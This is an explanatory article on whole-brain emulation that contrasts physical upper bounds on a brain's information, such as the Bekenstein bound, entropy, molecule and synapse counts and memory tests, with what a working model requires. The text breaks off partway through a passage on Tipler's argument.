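# Whole-brain emulation: upper bounds on a brain's information and what a working model requires

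## What a brain emulation is, and two different questions about its size

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. The resulting computer model would reproduce the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. No one has built such a model of a human brain, and existing models of worm, fish and fly brains leave out much of what those brains do.

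Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the idea its standard form in the technical report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. The report grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held on 26 and 27 May 2007. Specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology discussed what would have to work before emulation became feasible, and deliberately left personal identity and ethics for another time.

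The plan has three steps. The first is to scan the brain finely enough to show the smallest parts that matter, which in practice means preserving a dead brain and cutting it up. The second is to turn the scan into a model, using software that traces the cells, finds the connections between them and estimates the numbers that describe how each one behaves. The third is to run the model on a computer with enough memory and speed, attached to a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept most of this plan but gave equal weight to recording the activity of living brains. A scan of dead tissue can show which cells connect, but nobody can yet reliably work out how the cells behave from the connections alone.

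People want this for several reasons. Neuroscientists would get an experimental subject that they could stop, copy and alter. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, suggested in May 2026 that doctors could use a digital brain to study Alzheimer's disease or addiction and to try out drugs, without depending on scarce human tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom also had larger consequences in mind, such as an economy in which minds can be copied. Some researchers hope for artificial minds built like human ones, which might be easier to keep in line with human values. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, started from that last hope, but he writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of it. He now puts more weight on the scientific uses.

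Even so, the field is tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

### The parts of a brain and the parts of a model

A neuron is a nerve cell. The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion of them, though Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify that number and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. (Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. For a human, the uncertainty in the count is wider than that allowance.)

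Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and travel down a long fibre. Protein pores in the cell's membrane, called ion channels, produce the spike by opening and closing to let charged atoms through. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of synaptic strengths in a human brain at 10<sup>14</sup> or more. Neuromodulators are substances such as dopamine that change how neurons respond to their other signals. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for a few small animals, including the fruit fly, but not for a mouse or a human.

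A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can distinguish 2<sup>n</sup> possibilities. The state of a system is the values of all its variables at one moment, and the update rule is the equation or procedure that calculates the next state from the current one and the inputs. A parameter is a number in that rule that someone has to measure or fit.

A very simple model neuron shows how these fit together. Its state is a single voltage. Its update rule lets the voltage leak back towards a resting value, adds input from other neurons, and produces a spike and a reset when the voltage crosses a threshold. The leak rate, the threshold and the strength of each incoming synapse are parameters. Running the rule takes arithmetic, and engineers measure the speed of arithmetic in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is roughly the number of additions and multiplications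 a machine does each second.

### Emulation and simulation

Plenty of programs imitate some output of a brain without resembling one inside. The word "emulation" exists to exclude them. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed it from computer science and, in a footnote, gave it a fairly strict meaning. Take a system with state $x$, inputs $I$ and outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

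Here $f$ is the update rule and $g$ describes how the state produces outputs. A second system, with its own state $X$ and rule $F$, *simulates* the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling lets a model store a voltage as a binary number and still follow the same rule. A model that follows a different rule is not an emulation, even if a cleverly chosen readout gives the right outputs.

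(Taken literally, the definition rules out chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the two histories have nothing in common, and brains probably contain some chaos. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer version in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.)

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A simulation can therefore be trusted only in the kinds of situation in which someone has checked it, whereas there is some reason to expect a model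 that runs on the same causes as the original to be right in new ones.

The same test applies to newer projects. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a group at Stanford intends to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility. A model trained to match recordings might work internally as the brain does, but matching the recordings would not be enough to establish that.

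Every emulation copies a system's inner workings down to some level of detail, and the right level depends on what one wants to reproduce. An emulator that runs an old computer's programs on a new machine copies what matters to the programs, which is the bits the old machine stores and what its circuits do to them. It ignores the electronics, because modelling the currents in every component would be slow and would add almost nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom point out an exception: if the old machine produced a video effect by analogue means, reproducing that effect might require a detailed model of the circuit. The engineers who designed a computer can say which level is needed, but it is an open research question whether neurons and synapses are enough for a brain or whether a model must go down to individual molecules.

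### Two questions about size

Somebody who asks how much information a brain emulation needs may be asking either of two things.

One question is how much information a brain could contain at most. We can calculate this limit from physics and a few basic facts about the brain, such as its size and mass, without a theory of how brains work.

The other question is what must be specified for a model to behave like this brain. Answering it requires deciding which behaviour to reproduce, then specifying the variables that matter, the rules by which they change and the measured values for this individual, and no general law of physics supplies that list.

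A physicist who had never heard of software could weigh a laptop, estimate how many atoms it contains and put an upper bound on the number of distinguishable arrangements they could take. Her bound would be correct, but it would be the same whether the laptop was playing chess, doing the payroll or sitting idle with an empty disk. To build something that behaves like the laptop, she would have to find out that its circuits use one range of voltages for 0 and another for 1, which bits the memory holds, and what the processor does with them. She would then see that her bound far overestimates the information that matters, since nearly everything it counts is atomic motion that doesn't affect the program.

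*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 copied the processor of an early Atari games console. The team stripped off the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a light microscope and worked out the wiring of all 3,510 transistors. If each transistor is either on or off, 3,510 bits are enough to record which ones are on at any instant. The same upper bound applies to any circuit with 3,510 transistors, including a useless one. The simulated chip could play *Donkey Kong* because the team knew how the transistors were connected and how a transistor responds to its inputs.

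### What the roadmap takes for granted

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions on which their plan rests. Leaving aside the philosophical ones, which matter mainly for whether an emulation would have a mind, there are six:

- Computability. A computer can in principle calculate what a brain does, or else the parts it cannot calculate make no difference to behaviour.
- No need to understand the whole. It is enough to know the components and how they act on one another. (Their name for this is "non-organicism".)
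- Scale separation. Somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail at which a model can get the larger behaviour right without following everything smaller. If there is no such level, they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible.
- Tractable components. Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Tractable simulation. A computer that someone could actually build can run the model.
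- Brain-centredness. Accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some of the body, but not all of the body.

The Atari chip is decent evidence for the second of these. Once they had the working copy, Jonas and Kording studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience, such as disabling the transistors one at a time. This made no difference for 1,565 of them, stopped all three of the games they tried for 1,560, and stopped only one game for some of the rest. Even those transistors carry out simple operations like addition and have nothing to do with any particular game. None of the methods led to a real understanding of how the processor works. The copy ran anyway, because there was only one type of transistor and engineers already knew exactly how it behaves. Neurons come in hundreds of types and are partly random. The chip shows that a copy can work without anyone understanding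 the whole if the components are tractable, but for brains that is a separate assumption and has much less evidence behind it.

An upper bound on information gives only partial support for the claim that a brain is computable. The usual argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a physical system can. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) describes this as an unproven, empirical claim that most physicists and computer scientists accept by default. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Alan Turing, derived the thesis from assumptions about physics, including that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information.

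Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, give a short version of Gandy's proof. They divide space into equal cubes. If information has a bounded density, each cube has finitely many possible states. If signals have a bounded speed, the state of a cube a moment later depends only on the cube itself and its neighbours. If the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, one rule covers every cube. That rule is then a finite table, with one entry for each combination of states in a neighbourhood, so a computer can apply it by lookup. The proof also assumes that everything outside some finite region starts out quiet, so that the computer has only finitely many cubes to deal with.

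Arrighi and Dowek then show that the conclusion fails if any one of the five premises is removed. With unlimited signal speed, for instance, the laws could have the answers to an uncomputable problem built into them even if every cube held only a few bits. So the argument needs finite information, but it needs the other four premises too. The finite-information premise also has to be worded carefully, because a single quantum bit has a continuous range of possible states, which contradicts Gandy's wording. Arrighi and Dowek's quantum version of the theorem instead requires that a measurement on a finite region have finitely many possible outcomes, and it adds a technical restriction on the numbers that can describe a quantum state.

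Even if all of that is correct and brains are computable, the computation is not necessarily feasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom say. The table in Gandy's proof illustrates the difference. If each cube holds only 10 bits, a cube and its neighbours, 27 cubes in all, hold 270 bits, so the table needs 2<sup>270</sup> entries, about 2 × 10<sup>81</sup>. That is comparable to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A low enough upper bound on the brain's information would at least have shown that some buildable machine could store the brain's state, but the bounds from physics are far above the memory of any computer.

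Nobody runs simulations from a table like that. Known laws of physics compress it into a few equations, and a good model of a neuron would compress it much further. The scale-separation assumption is that a compact rule at the level of neurons would still give the right behaviour. A limit on how much information the brain can hold is not evidence for or against that assumption.

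## Calculating an upper bound on the brain's information

Published figures for the information in a human brain run from about 10<sup>9</sup> bits to about 10<sup>42</sup>. They differ because they measure different things, and hardly any of the spread comes from doubt about the brain's size or the laws of physics. Four of the six results below need only physics, some chemistry and a few measurements such as the brain's mass. The two lowest, based on synapses and on memory tests, start with a theory about where the information is or which information matters.

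The physical limits on storage all convert entropy into bits. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with an object's overall description, such as its volume and temperature. With $W$ equally likely arrangements the entropy is $S = k \ln W$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Picking out one arrangement takes $\log_2 W$ yes-or-no answers, so the number of bits is

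$$I = \frac{S}{k \ln 2}$$

as Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains. One bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10<sup>−24</sup> joules per kelvin.

### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the entropy of any object of a given size and energy. In bits, it is

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $R$ is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, $E$ is its total energy, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. The energy includes the rest energy $mc^2$, which for a brain is practically all of it.

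A 2012 version of Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* works the example that people usually quote. It takes a brain of 1.5 kg and 1,260 cm³, and a sphere of that volume has a radius of 6.7 cm. Then:

- $E = mc^2 = 1.5 \times (3.00 \times 10^8)^2 \approx 1.35 \times 10^{17}$ joules
- $2\pi R E = 2\pi \times 0.067 \times 1.35 \times 10^{17} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{16}$ joule-metres
- $\hbar c \ln 2 \approx 2.19 \times 10^{-26}$ joule-metres
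- $I \le 2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits

(Strictly, the radius is too small. A sphere with the same volume as a brain does not enclose a brain, which is roughly 17 cm from front to back. Using 8.5 cm gives 3.3 × 10<sup>42</sup>. The bound is proportional to the radius and to the mass, so quibbles of this sort never change it much.)

Bekenstein got there by thinking about black holes. A black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from inside which nothing escapes. Bekenstein assumed that the total entropy of black holes and everything else never decreases. Now drop in an object with energy $E$ and entropy $S$. Its entropy disappears from the outside world, so the hole's entropy has to rise by at least $S$. A hole of mass $M$ has radius $r = 2GM/c^2$ and entropy $4\pi k G M^2/\hbar c$, where $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant. Adding a small mass $E/c^2$ raises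 that entropy by

$$\frac{8\pi k G M E}{\hbar c^3} = \frac{4\pi k\, r E}{\hbar c}$$

The hole must be big enough to contain the object. If $r$ is about equal to $R$, $G$ cancels and we get $S \le 4\pi k R E/\hbar c$, which is Bekenstein's bound apart from a factor of two. The original, more careful argument has the object enter at the horizon with the least possible energy, which gives $2\pi$ in place of $4\pi$.

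The physicists William Unruh and Robert Wald disputed the argument, pointing out that quantum effects near the horizon would buoy the object up and so change the energy it brings in. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2005), Bekenstein replied that an amended derivation still works, though some versions give a larger coefficient. He considered the bound uncontroversial for complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak, as a brain's is.

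A deeper problem was that nobody could define both sides of the inequality precisely. In quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, even empty space has fluctuations, and those inside a region are correlated with those outside. As a result, any region with a sharp boundary has infinite entropy, whether or not it contains anything. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, dealt with this by subtracting the entropy of the empty region. If $\rho$ describes the region with the object in it and $\rho_0$ describes the same region empty, the difference between their entropies, $\Delta S$, is finite. For the other side of the inequality, Casini wrote the empty state as $\rho_0 = e^{-K}/Z$, where $Z$ is a normalising number. $K$ acts as a kind of local energy, and $\Delta K$ is the amount by which the object raises its average value.

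The proof then takes one line. The relative entropy of two states measures how well someone could tell them apart by measurements inside the region, and mathematicians had long known that it is never negative. In units where $k = 1$,

$$\mathrm{tr}(\rho \ln \rho) - \mathrm{tr}(\rho \ln \rho_0) = \Delta K - \Delta S \ge 0$$

and so $\Delta S \le \Delta K$. For an object well inside a region with a single flat edge, $\Delta K$ is about $2\pi R E/\hbar c$, with $R$ now the distance to the edge. That recovers Bekenstein's formula. In other cases $K$ can look quite different, so Casini proved a precise relative of the 1981 inequality and not the inequality word for word. The black holes turn out to be dispensable: *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the physics behind the bound is just quantum mechanics and special relativity.

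Theorists are still working on variants. Longo's *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (2024) proves that the relative entropy itself is at most $2\pi R$ times the energy (with $\hbar = c = 1$) for a state confined to a region of width $2R$. *Relative entropy for $\lambda \phi^4$ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for a simple model of a self-interacting field.

It is less settled whether this amounts to a universal limit on *information*. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call that reading "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a sender who can act anywhere in space and a receiver confined to part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether a quantum state matches a given one, obeyed it only when they restricted the sender too. I don't think someone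 estimating a brain's information needs to worry about this, because real brains are far below the limit.

### Why a brain falls so far below it

The rest energy of 1.5 kg is about equal to the energy released by exploding 32 million tonnes of TNT. The bound counts all of this energy, but nearly all of it is in the mass of the brain's particles and does not increase the number of ways the brain can be arranged.

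Bekenstein calculated that the entropy of $N$ identical particles moving much more slowly than light is below the bound by a factor of at least about $4N^{1/3}$. If we treat the brain as 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> water molecules with no internal structure, this factor is about 1.4 × 10<sup>9</sup>, which lowers the limit from 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits to about 2 × 10<sup>33</sup> bits.

Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter in a one-litre box, with all its rest energy freed for computing. *Molecular Electronics* gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10<sup>8</sup> kelvin and an entropy of 2.04 × 10<sup>8</sup> joules per kelvin, or 2.13 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, for the case in which radiation dominates. Even if a box could hold matter in this state, the information would be a factor of about 10<sup>11</sup> below the Bekenstein bound for a kilogram of that size.

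The bound also far exceeds the information in a single atom. Frank Tipler calculates in *Genesis* that the bound allows a hydrogen atom about 4 × 10<sup>6</sup> bits, whereas the atom typically holds far less than one.

The bound is so loose partly because it covers everything. In *The Limits of Information*, Bekenstein explains that the entropy in question includes atoms, nuclei, quarks and whatever may lie deeper. This is also its strength: nobody can escape it by suggesting that the brain stores information in some undiscovered way. (There is an even looser limit, the holographic bound, which depends only on surface area. For a sphere of 6.7 cm radius it gives about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> bits.)

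### The entropy of 1.4 kg of water

A much lower limit applies if the brain stays at body temperature and its atoms stay intact. Chemists have measured the entropy of ordinary substances, and most of a brain is water.

The reference value for liquid water at 25 °C, from the CODATA tables of thermodynamic constants, is 69.95 joules per kelvin per mole. One can get a figure of this kind by warming ice from near absolute zero, dividing the heat it absorbs at each step by the temperature, and adding up the results, with a small correction for disorder that remains in the ice even at the start. If the whole brain is water:

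- 1,400 g ÷ 18.0 g per mole ≈ 77.7 moles
- 77.7 × 69.95 ≈ 5,440 joules per kelvin
- 5,440 ÷ (9.57 × 10<sup>−24</sup>) ≈ 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits

At 37 °C the entropy rises by about 4% to roughly 5.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits, which is between 12 and 13 bits per molecule.

This figure is about how many more bits, on average, someone who already knew the brain's temperature and composition would need to specify its exact microscopic state, including the motion of its molecules. About a fifth of a real brain is protein, fat and other material with less entropy per gram than water, so treating the whole brain as water overestimates the figure, though not by enough to matter here.

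Very little of this information could be memory. Water molecules turn and change neighbours within picoseconds, so almost all of those bits are out of date long before a neuron can fire. The entropy limits how much information the brain's matter can hold at an instant, regardless of how long each bit lasts.

### Counting molecules

Another approach is to ask how long a list of the brain's molecules would have to be, as the computer scientist Ralph Merkle did in a 1994 article for *Cryonics* magazine. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can repair them. Merkle wanted to show that a computer could in principle store a description of a frozen brain detailed enough for the repair.

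Merkle takes a brain of 1,400 grams that is 80% water:

$$\frac{1400 \times 0.8}{18} \times 6.02 \times 10^{23} \approx 4 \times 10^{25} \text{ water molecules}$$

There are also about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> lipid molecules, which make up cell membranes, and 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> protein molecules.

To describe one molecule, Merkle starts with 33 bits for each of three coordinates, 20 bits for the type of molecule and 30 for its orientation, or about 150 bits. Neighbouring molecules are close together, so giving each position relative to the previous one takes only 10 bits per coordinate, which reduces the total to 80. Merkle says that further tricks could bring it down to 50 or less. A protein takes no more bits to describe than a water molecule, because its type already determines where its thousands of atoms normally go.

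In a mailing-list post, *Information content of the brain* (1999), the programmer Hal Finney multiplied two of Merkle's figures, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 50, to get 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> bits. People often attribute this result to Merkle, but his article treats water in bulk instead of listing each molecule, and works with a description of about 10<sup>25</sup> bits. The lipids alone, at 50 bits each, account for 10<sup>25</sup> bits. Finney's calculation is valid if the description must list every water molecule.

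Merkle's result is about three times the entropy figure, even though the list leaves out motion, because it allows a generous 50 bits per water molecule. The measured entropy, including motion, is under 13 bits per molecule. I would treat the two results as roughly in agreement, which means that any description of an ordinary brain down to its molecules needs somewhere around 10<sup>27</sup> bits, and far fewer if the water molecules don't have to be listed.

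### Counting synapses

Estimates based on synapses are at least twelve orders of magnitude smaller, because they ignore nearly all of the molecules. The usual theory is that long-term memories consist of changes in the strength and pattern of synapses. Merkle's 1994 article quotes a simple estimate by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who multiplies 10<sup>10</sup> neurons in the cortex by a thousand usable synapses each and about one bit per synapse to get 10<sup>13</sup> bits.

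The figure of one bit per synapse was a guess, but Bartol and colleagues (2015) found a way to measure the number of bits in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They then looked for places where one axon (a neuron's output fibre) made two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving cell. Two such synapses have had the same signals from the sending and receiving cells, so they should be equally strong if experience sets their strength. Bartol and colleagues could not measure strength directly, so they compared the synapses' sizes, because larger synapses are generally stronger.

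The synapses in each pair were very close in size, while sizes across the whole sample varied about sixtyfold. The differences within pairs were small enough for at least 26 distinguishable sizes to fit into that range, which gives $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits per synapse. The same group later applied information theory more directly in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat et al., 2024) and found 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse.

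For the number of synapses, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. So:

$$10^{14} \times 4.7 \approx 5 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits}, \qquad 10^{15} \times 4.7 \approx 5 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

or roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. The later figure of 4.1 to 4.59 bits makes almost no difference, because the count of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

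This total is not an upper bound on the brain's information. The upper bound in the 2015 paper's title is on how much synapses vary when they ought to be equal, which gives a *lower* bound on the number of distinguishable strengths. The total could also be too low because the brain stores information elsewhere, for instance in the ion channels of its neurons. It could be too high because many synapses may carry the same information, or because synapses in the rest of a human brain may be less precise than those in a small sample of rat hippocampus.

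The estimate of 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits also leaves out the wiring. The 4.7 bits for each synapse record its strength but not which cells it joins. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of targets for 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, several times more than their strengths need. A more efficient list would be shorter, since most neurons connect mainly to their neighbours.

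### What people can remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, studied memory without analyzing the brain's hardware. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. Merkle (1988) describes the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*.

Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to allow for what an intelligent person could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided by the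 time spent learning.

The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Seventy years is about 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a person who is awake for two-thirds of that time accumulates about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits at this rate. Merkle puts the lifetime total at "somewhat over" 10<sup>9</sup> bits, a few hundred megabytes, and thinks this is right to within a factor of ten.

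That is a very small number. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, it allows only one remembered bit for every million of them. (Merkle contrasts it with an early figure of 10<sup>20</sup> bits from John von Neumann, who had added up all the nerve impulses in a lifetime.)

Landauer's figure of 10<sup>9</sup> bits estimates how much learned material people can show they have retained. I think it is useful for that purpose, but very easy to misuse as a description of the whole person. His method doesn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle, or the short-term memory used in thinking. More importantly, it measures only what a person adds by studying. The subjects in a reading test already know the language, and none of that knowledge counts towards the two bits per second they gain from the passage. The method also doesn't measure how a particular brain sees, decides or gets angry, except where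 those things affect the results of a memory test.

### Bits erased per second

The figures so far are amounts of information, but one can also limit how fast the brain processes information. Lloyd uses quantum mechanics to derive an absolute limit of $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second for a system with energy $E$. That is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> for his one-kilogram laptop and about 8 × 10<sup>50</sup> for a brain. Like the Bekenstein bound, this limit is useless because it counts all the rest energy.

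A more informative limit uses the brain's actual power consumption. It depends on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer (a different Landauer) published in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its previous value. This reduces two possible states to one, so the memory's entropy falls by $k \ln 2$. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature $T$ requires releasing at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy into them as heat.

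Carlsmith applies this to a brain at 310 kelvin, which is body temperature:

- $kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit
- 20 watts ÷ (3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second

Twenty watts is at the high end of the published range of 10 to 20, and rough estimates suggest that 40% of the brain's energy goes on tasks other than signalling. The calculation doesn't subtract that share, so any error from including it makes the upper bound too high rather than too low.

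Carlsmith wanted a limit on FLOP/s, which the physics alone doesn't give. He calls his argument the "limit method". An ordinary computer operation takes two *n*-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least *n* bits unless the machine saves an input. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could therefore perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Current digital multiplier designs also erase bits in intermediate steps, about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the figure to about 10<sup>19</sup>. If each operation erases only a single bit, the limit is the full 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

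But the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it would take to rebuild an old bridge, given that its builders used no more than 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is brick and every brick needs a pound of mortar, 100,000 bricks are enough. If the bridge is steel, knowing the amount of mortar helps very little. Getting from erasures to FLOP/s also requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation.

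Neither follows from Landauer's principle. In theory a computer can do any calculation reversibly, keeping enough information at each step to run backwards, and so avoid nearly all erasures. The case against brains working this way comes mostly from biology. A single spike in the cortex dissipates around 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> times $kT$. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 25 $kT$, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> of them per second. The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would mean less than 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

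Jess Riedel of NTT Research, one of several physicists Carlsmith consulted, was convinced by the limit on erasures, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). He also thought it very reasonable to infer a limit on FLOP/s, but only if a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. He would find it fairly shocking if it could not. He expected the true figure to be much lower than the limit, because cell maintenance and similar processes that compute nothing produce most of the entropy in a brain.

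David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute is more critical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he accepts the number of erasures as a back-of-the-envelope bound, but says that a rigorous calculation would take a large research project. Landauer's original formula covers a simple case with two equally likely states and one heat bath. A brain is an open system that has several heat baths, constantly takes in new inputs, and runs many computations at once.

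Wolpert and Riedel disagree about reversible computing. Wolpert thinks it saves nothing, because one has to erase everything the machine stored along the way before reusing it. Riedel replies that a reversible computer has to erase only its inputs and outputs, which for most interesting calculations are much smaller than the intermediate results. If Wolpert is right, reversible computing is no longer one of the loopholes in the step from erasures to FLOP/s.

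Wolpert's other objection is that a brain carries out some operations directly through its chemistry, and these could take a lot of computation to imitate in silicon. This matters more for emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's internal causes, while Carlsmith was asking how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the same *tasks* by any method. Modeling one chemical event that erases a single bit, or none, might take thousands of FLOPs, and Landauer's principle doesn't rule that out.

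Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the tasks need more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, and more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough. He says this is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not "a hard physical limit imposing a clean upper bound".

A theory of how the brain works can greatly lower a limit of this kind. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) takes the basic operation to be a nerve impulse travelling one millimetre, which uses about 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules. At 10 watts, the brain can do at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations per second. Nearly all of the difference between this limit and 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> comes from the assumption about what counts as an operation.

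### Finney's gap

In his 1999 post, Finney compared Cherniak's 10<sup>13</sup> bits with the 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> he had worked out from Merkle's figures. He called the gap "embarrassingly large" and said it made him wonder whether the estimates had any value.

The two numbers estimate different quantities. The higher one is based on 50 bits for each of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, and the lower one on a single bit for each of the 10<sup>13</sup> synapses in Cherniak's count. That leaves one bit for every four trillion molecules in the lower estimate. Anyone who prefers 10<sup>13</sup> is therefore making a very strong claim about which differences between molecules affect what a brain does. The claim may well be roughly right, and Finney himself suspected that a much coarser description than Merkle's would be enough, but the evidence for it has to come from neuroscience.

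The table lists the results that rest on physics and chemistry first.

| Calculation | Inputs | Result | What the number covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound | 1.5 kg; radius 6.7 cm | 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits | Every physical state of anything with this mass and size | Weak gravity; a complete system |
| Thermodynamic entropy | 1.4 kg of water; 70 J per kelvin per mole | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits | The exact microscopic state at body temperature | The brain is close enough to water |
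| Molecule count | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules; 50 bits each | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> bits | The type, position and orientation of every molecule | Motion and finer detail can be left out |
| Limit on erasure | 20 watts; 310 kelvin | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second | Bits erased, not FLOP/s | Landauer's principle applies to the brain as a whole |
| Synaptic strengths | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses; 4.7 bits each | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits | How strong each synapse is, without the wiring | Strength is what matters; rat hippocampus is typical |
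| Remembered material | 2 bits per second over a lifetime | About 10<sup>9</sup> bits | Learned material that shows up in tests | Memory tests capture the information that matters |

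## Why a bound does not supply a model

If the Bekenstein bound holds, a brain has finitely many distinguishable states. A limit of 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits allows at most 2 to that power, which is roughly a 1 followed by 8 × 10<sup>41</sup> zeros. A finite memory could therefore record every difference in a brain's condition that a measurement could reveal, which would be impossible if the brain's behaviour depended on measurable quantities with endlessly many meaningful decimal places.

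### Tipler's argument

The physicist Frank Tipler put this to a very ambitious use. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, predicts that computers in the far future will bring back everyone who has died, by running emulations that are exact down to the quantum state. The book's cosmology hasn't aged well. It needs the universe to collapse, with computing capacity growing without limit on the way, and in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. But the step from the bound to an emulation doesn't depend on the cosmology:

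- In convenient units, the bound is 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. (The coefficient is $2\pi c/\hbar \ln 2$, or 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup>, so Tipler has rounded up.)
- A person weighs less than 100 kg and fits inside a sphere of radius 1 metre. That gives at most 3 × 10<sup>45</sup> bits, or about $10^{10^{45}}$ states.
- Nothing can change its state completely in less time than light takes to cross it. Dividing the bound by the crossing time, $2R/c$, cancels the radius and leaves 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> bits per second for each kilogram. A person of 100 kg therefore changes state at most 4 × 10<sup>53</sup> times per second.

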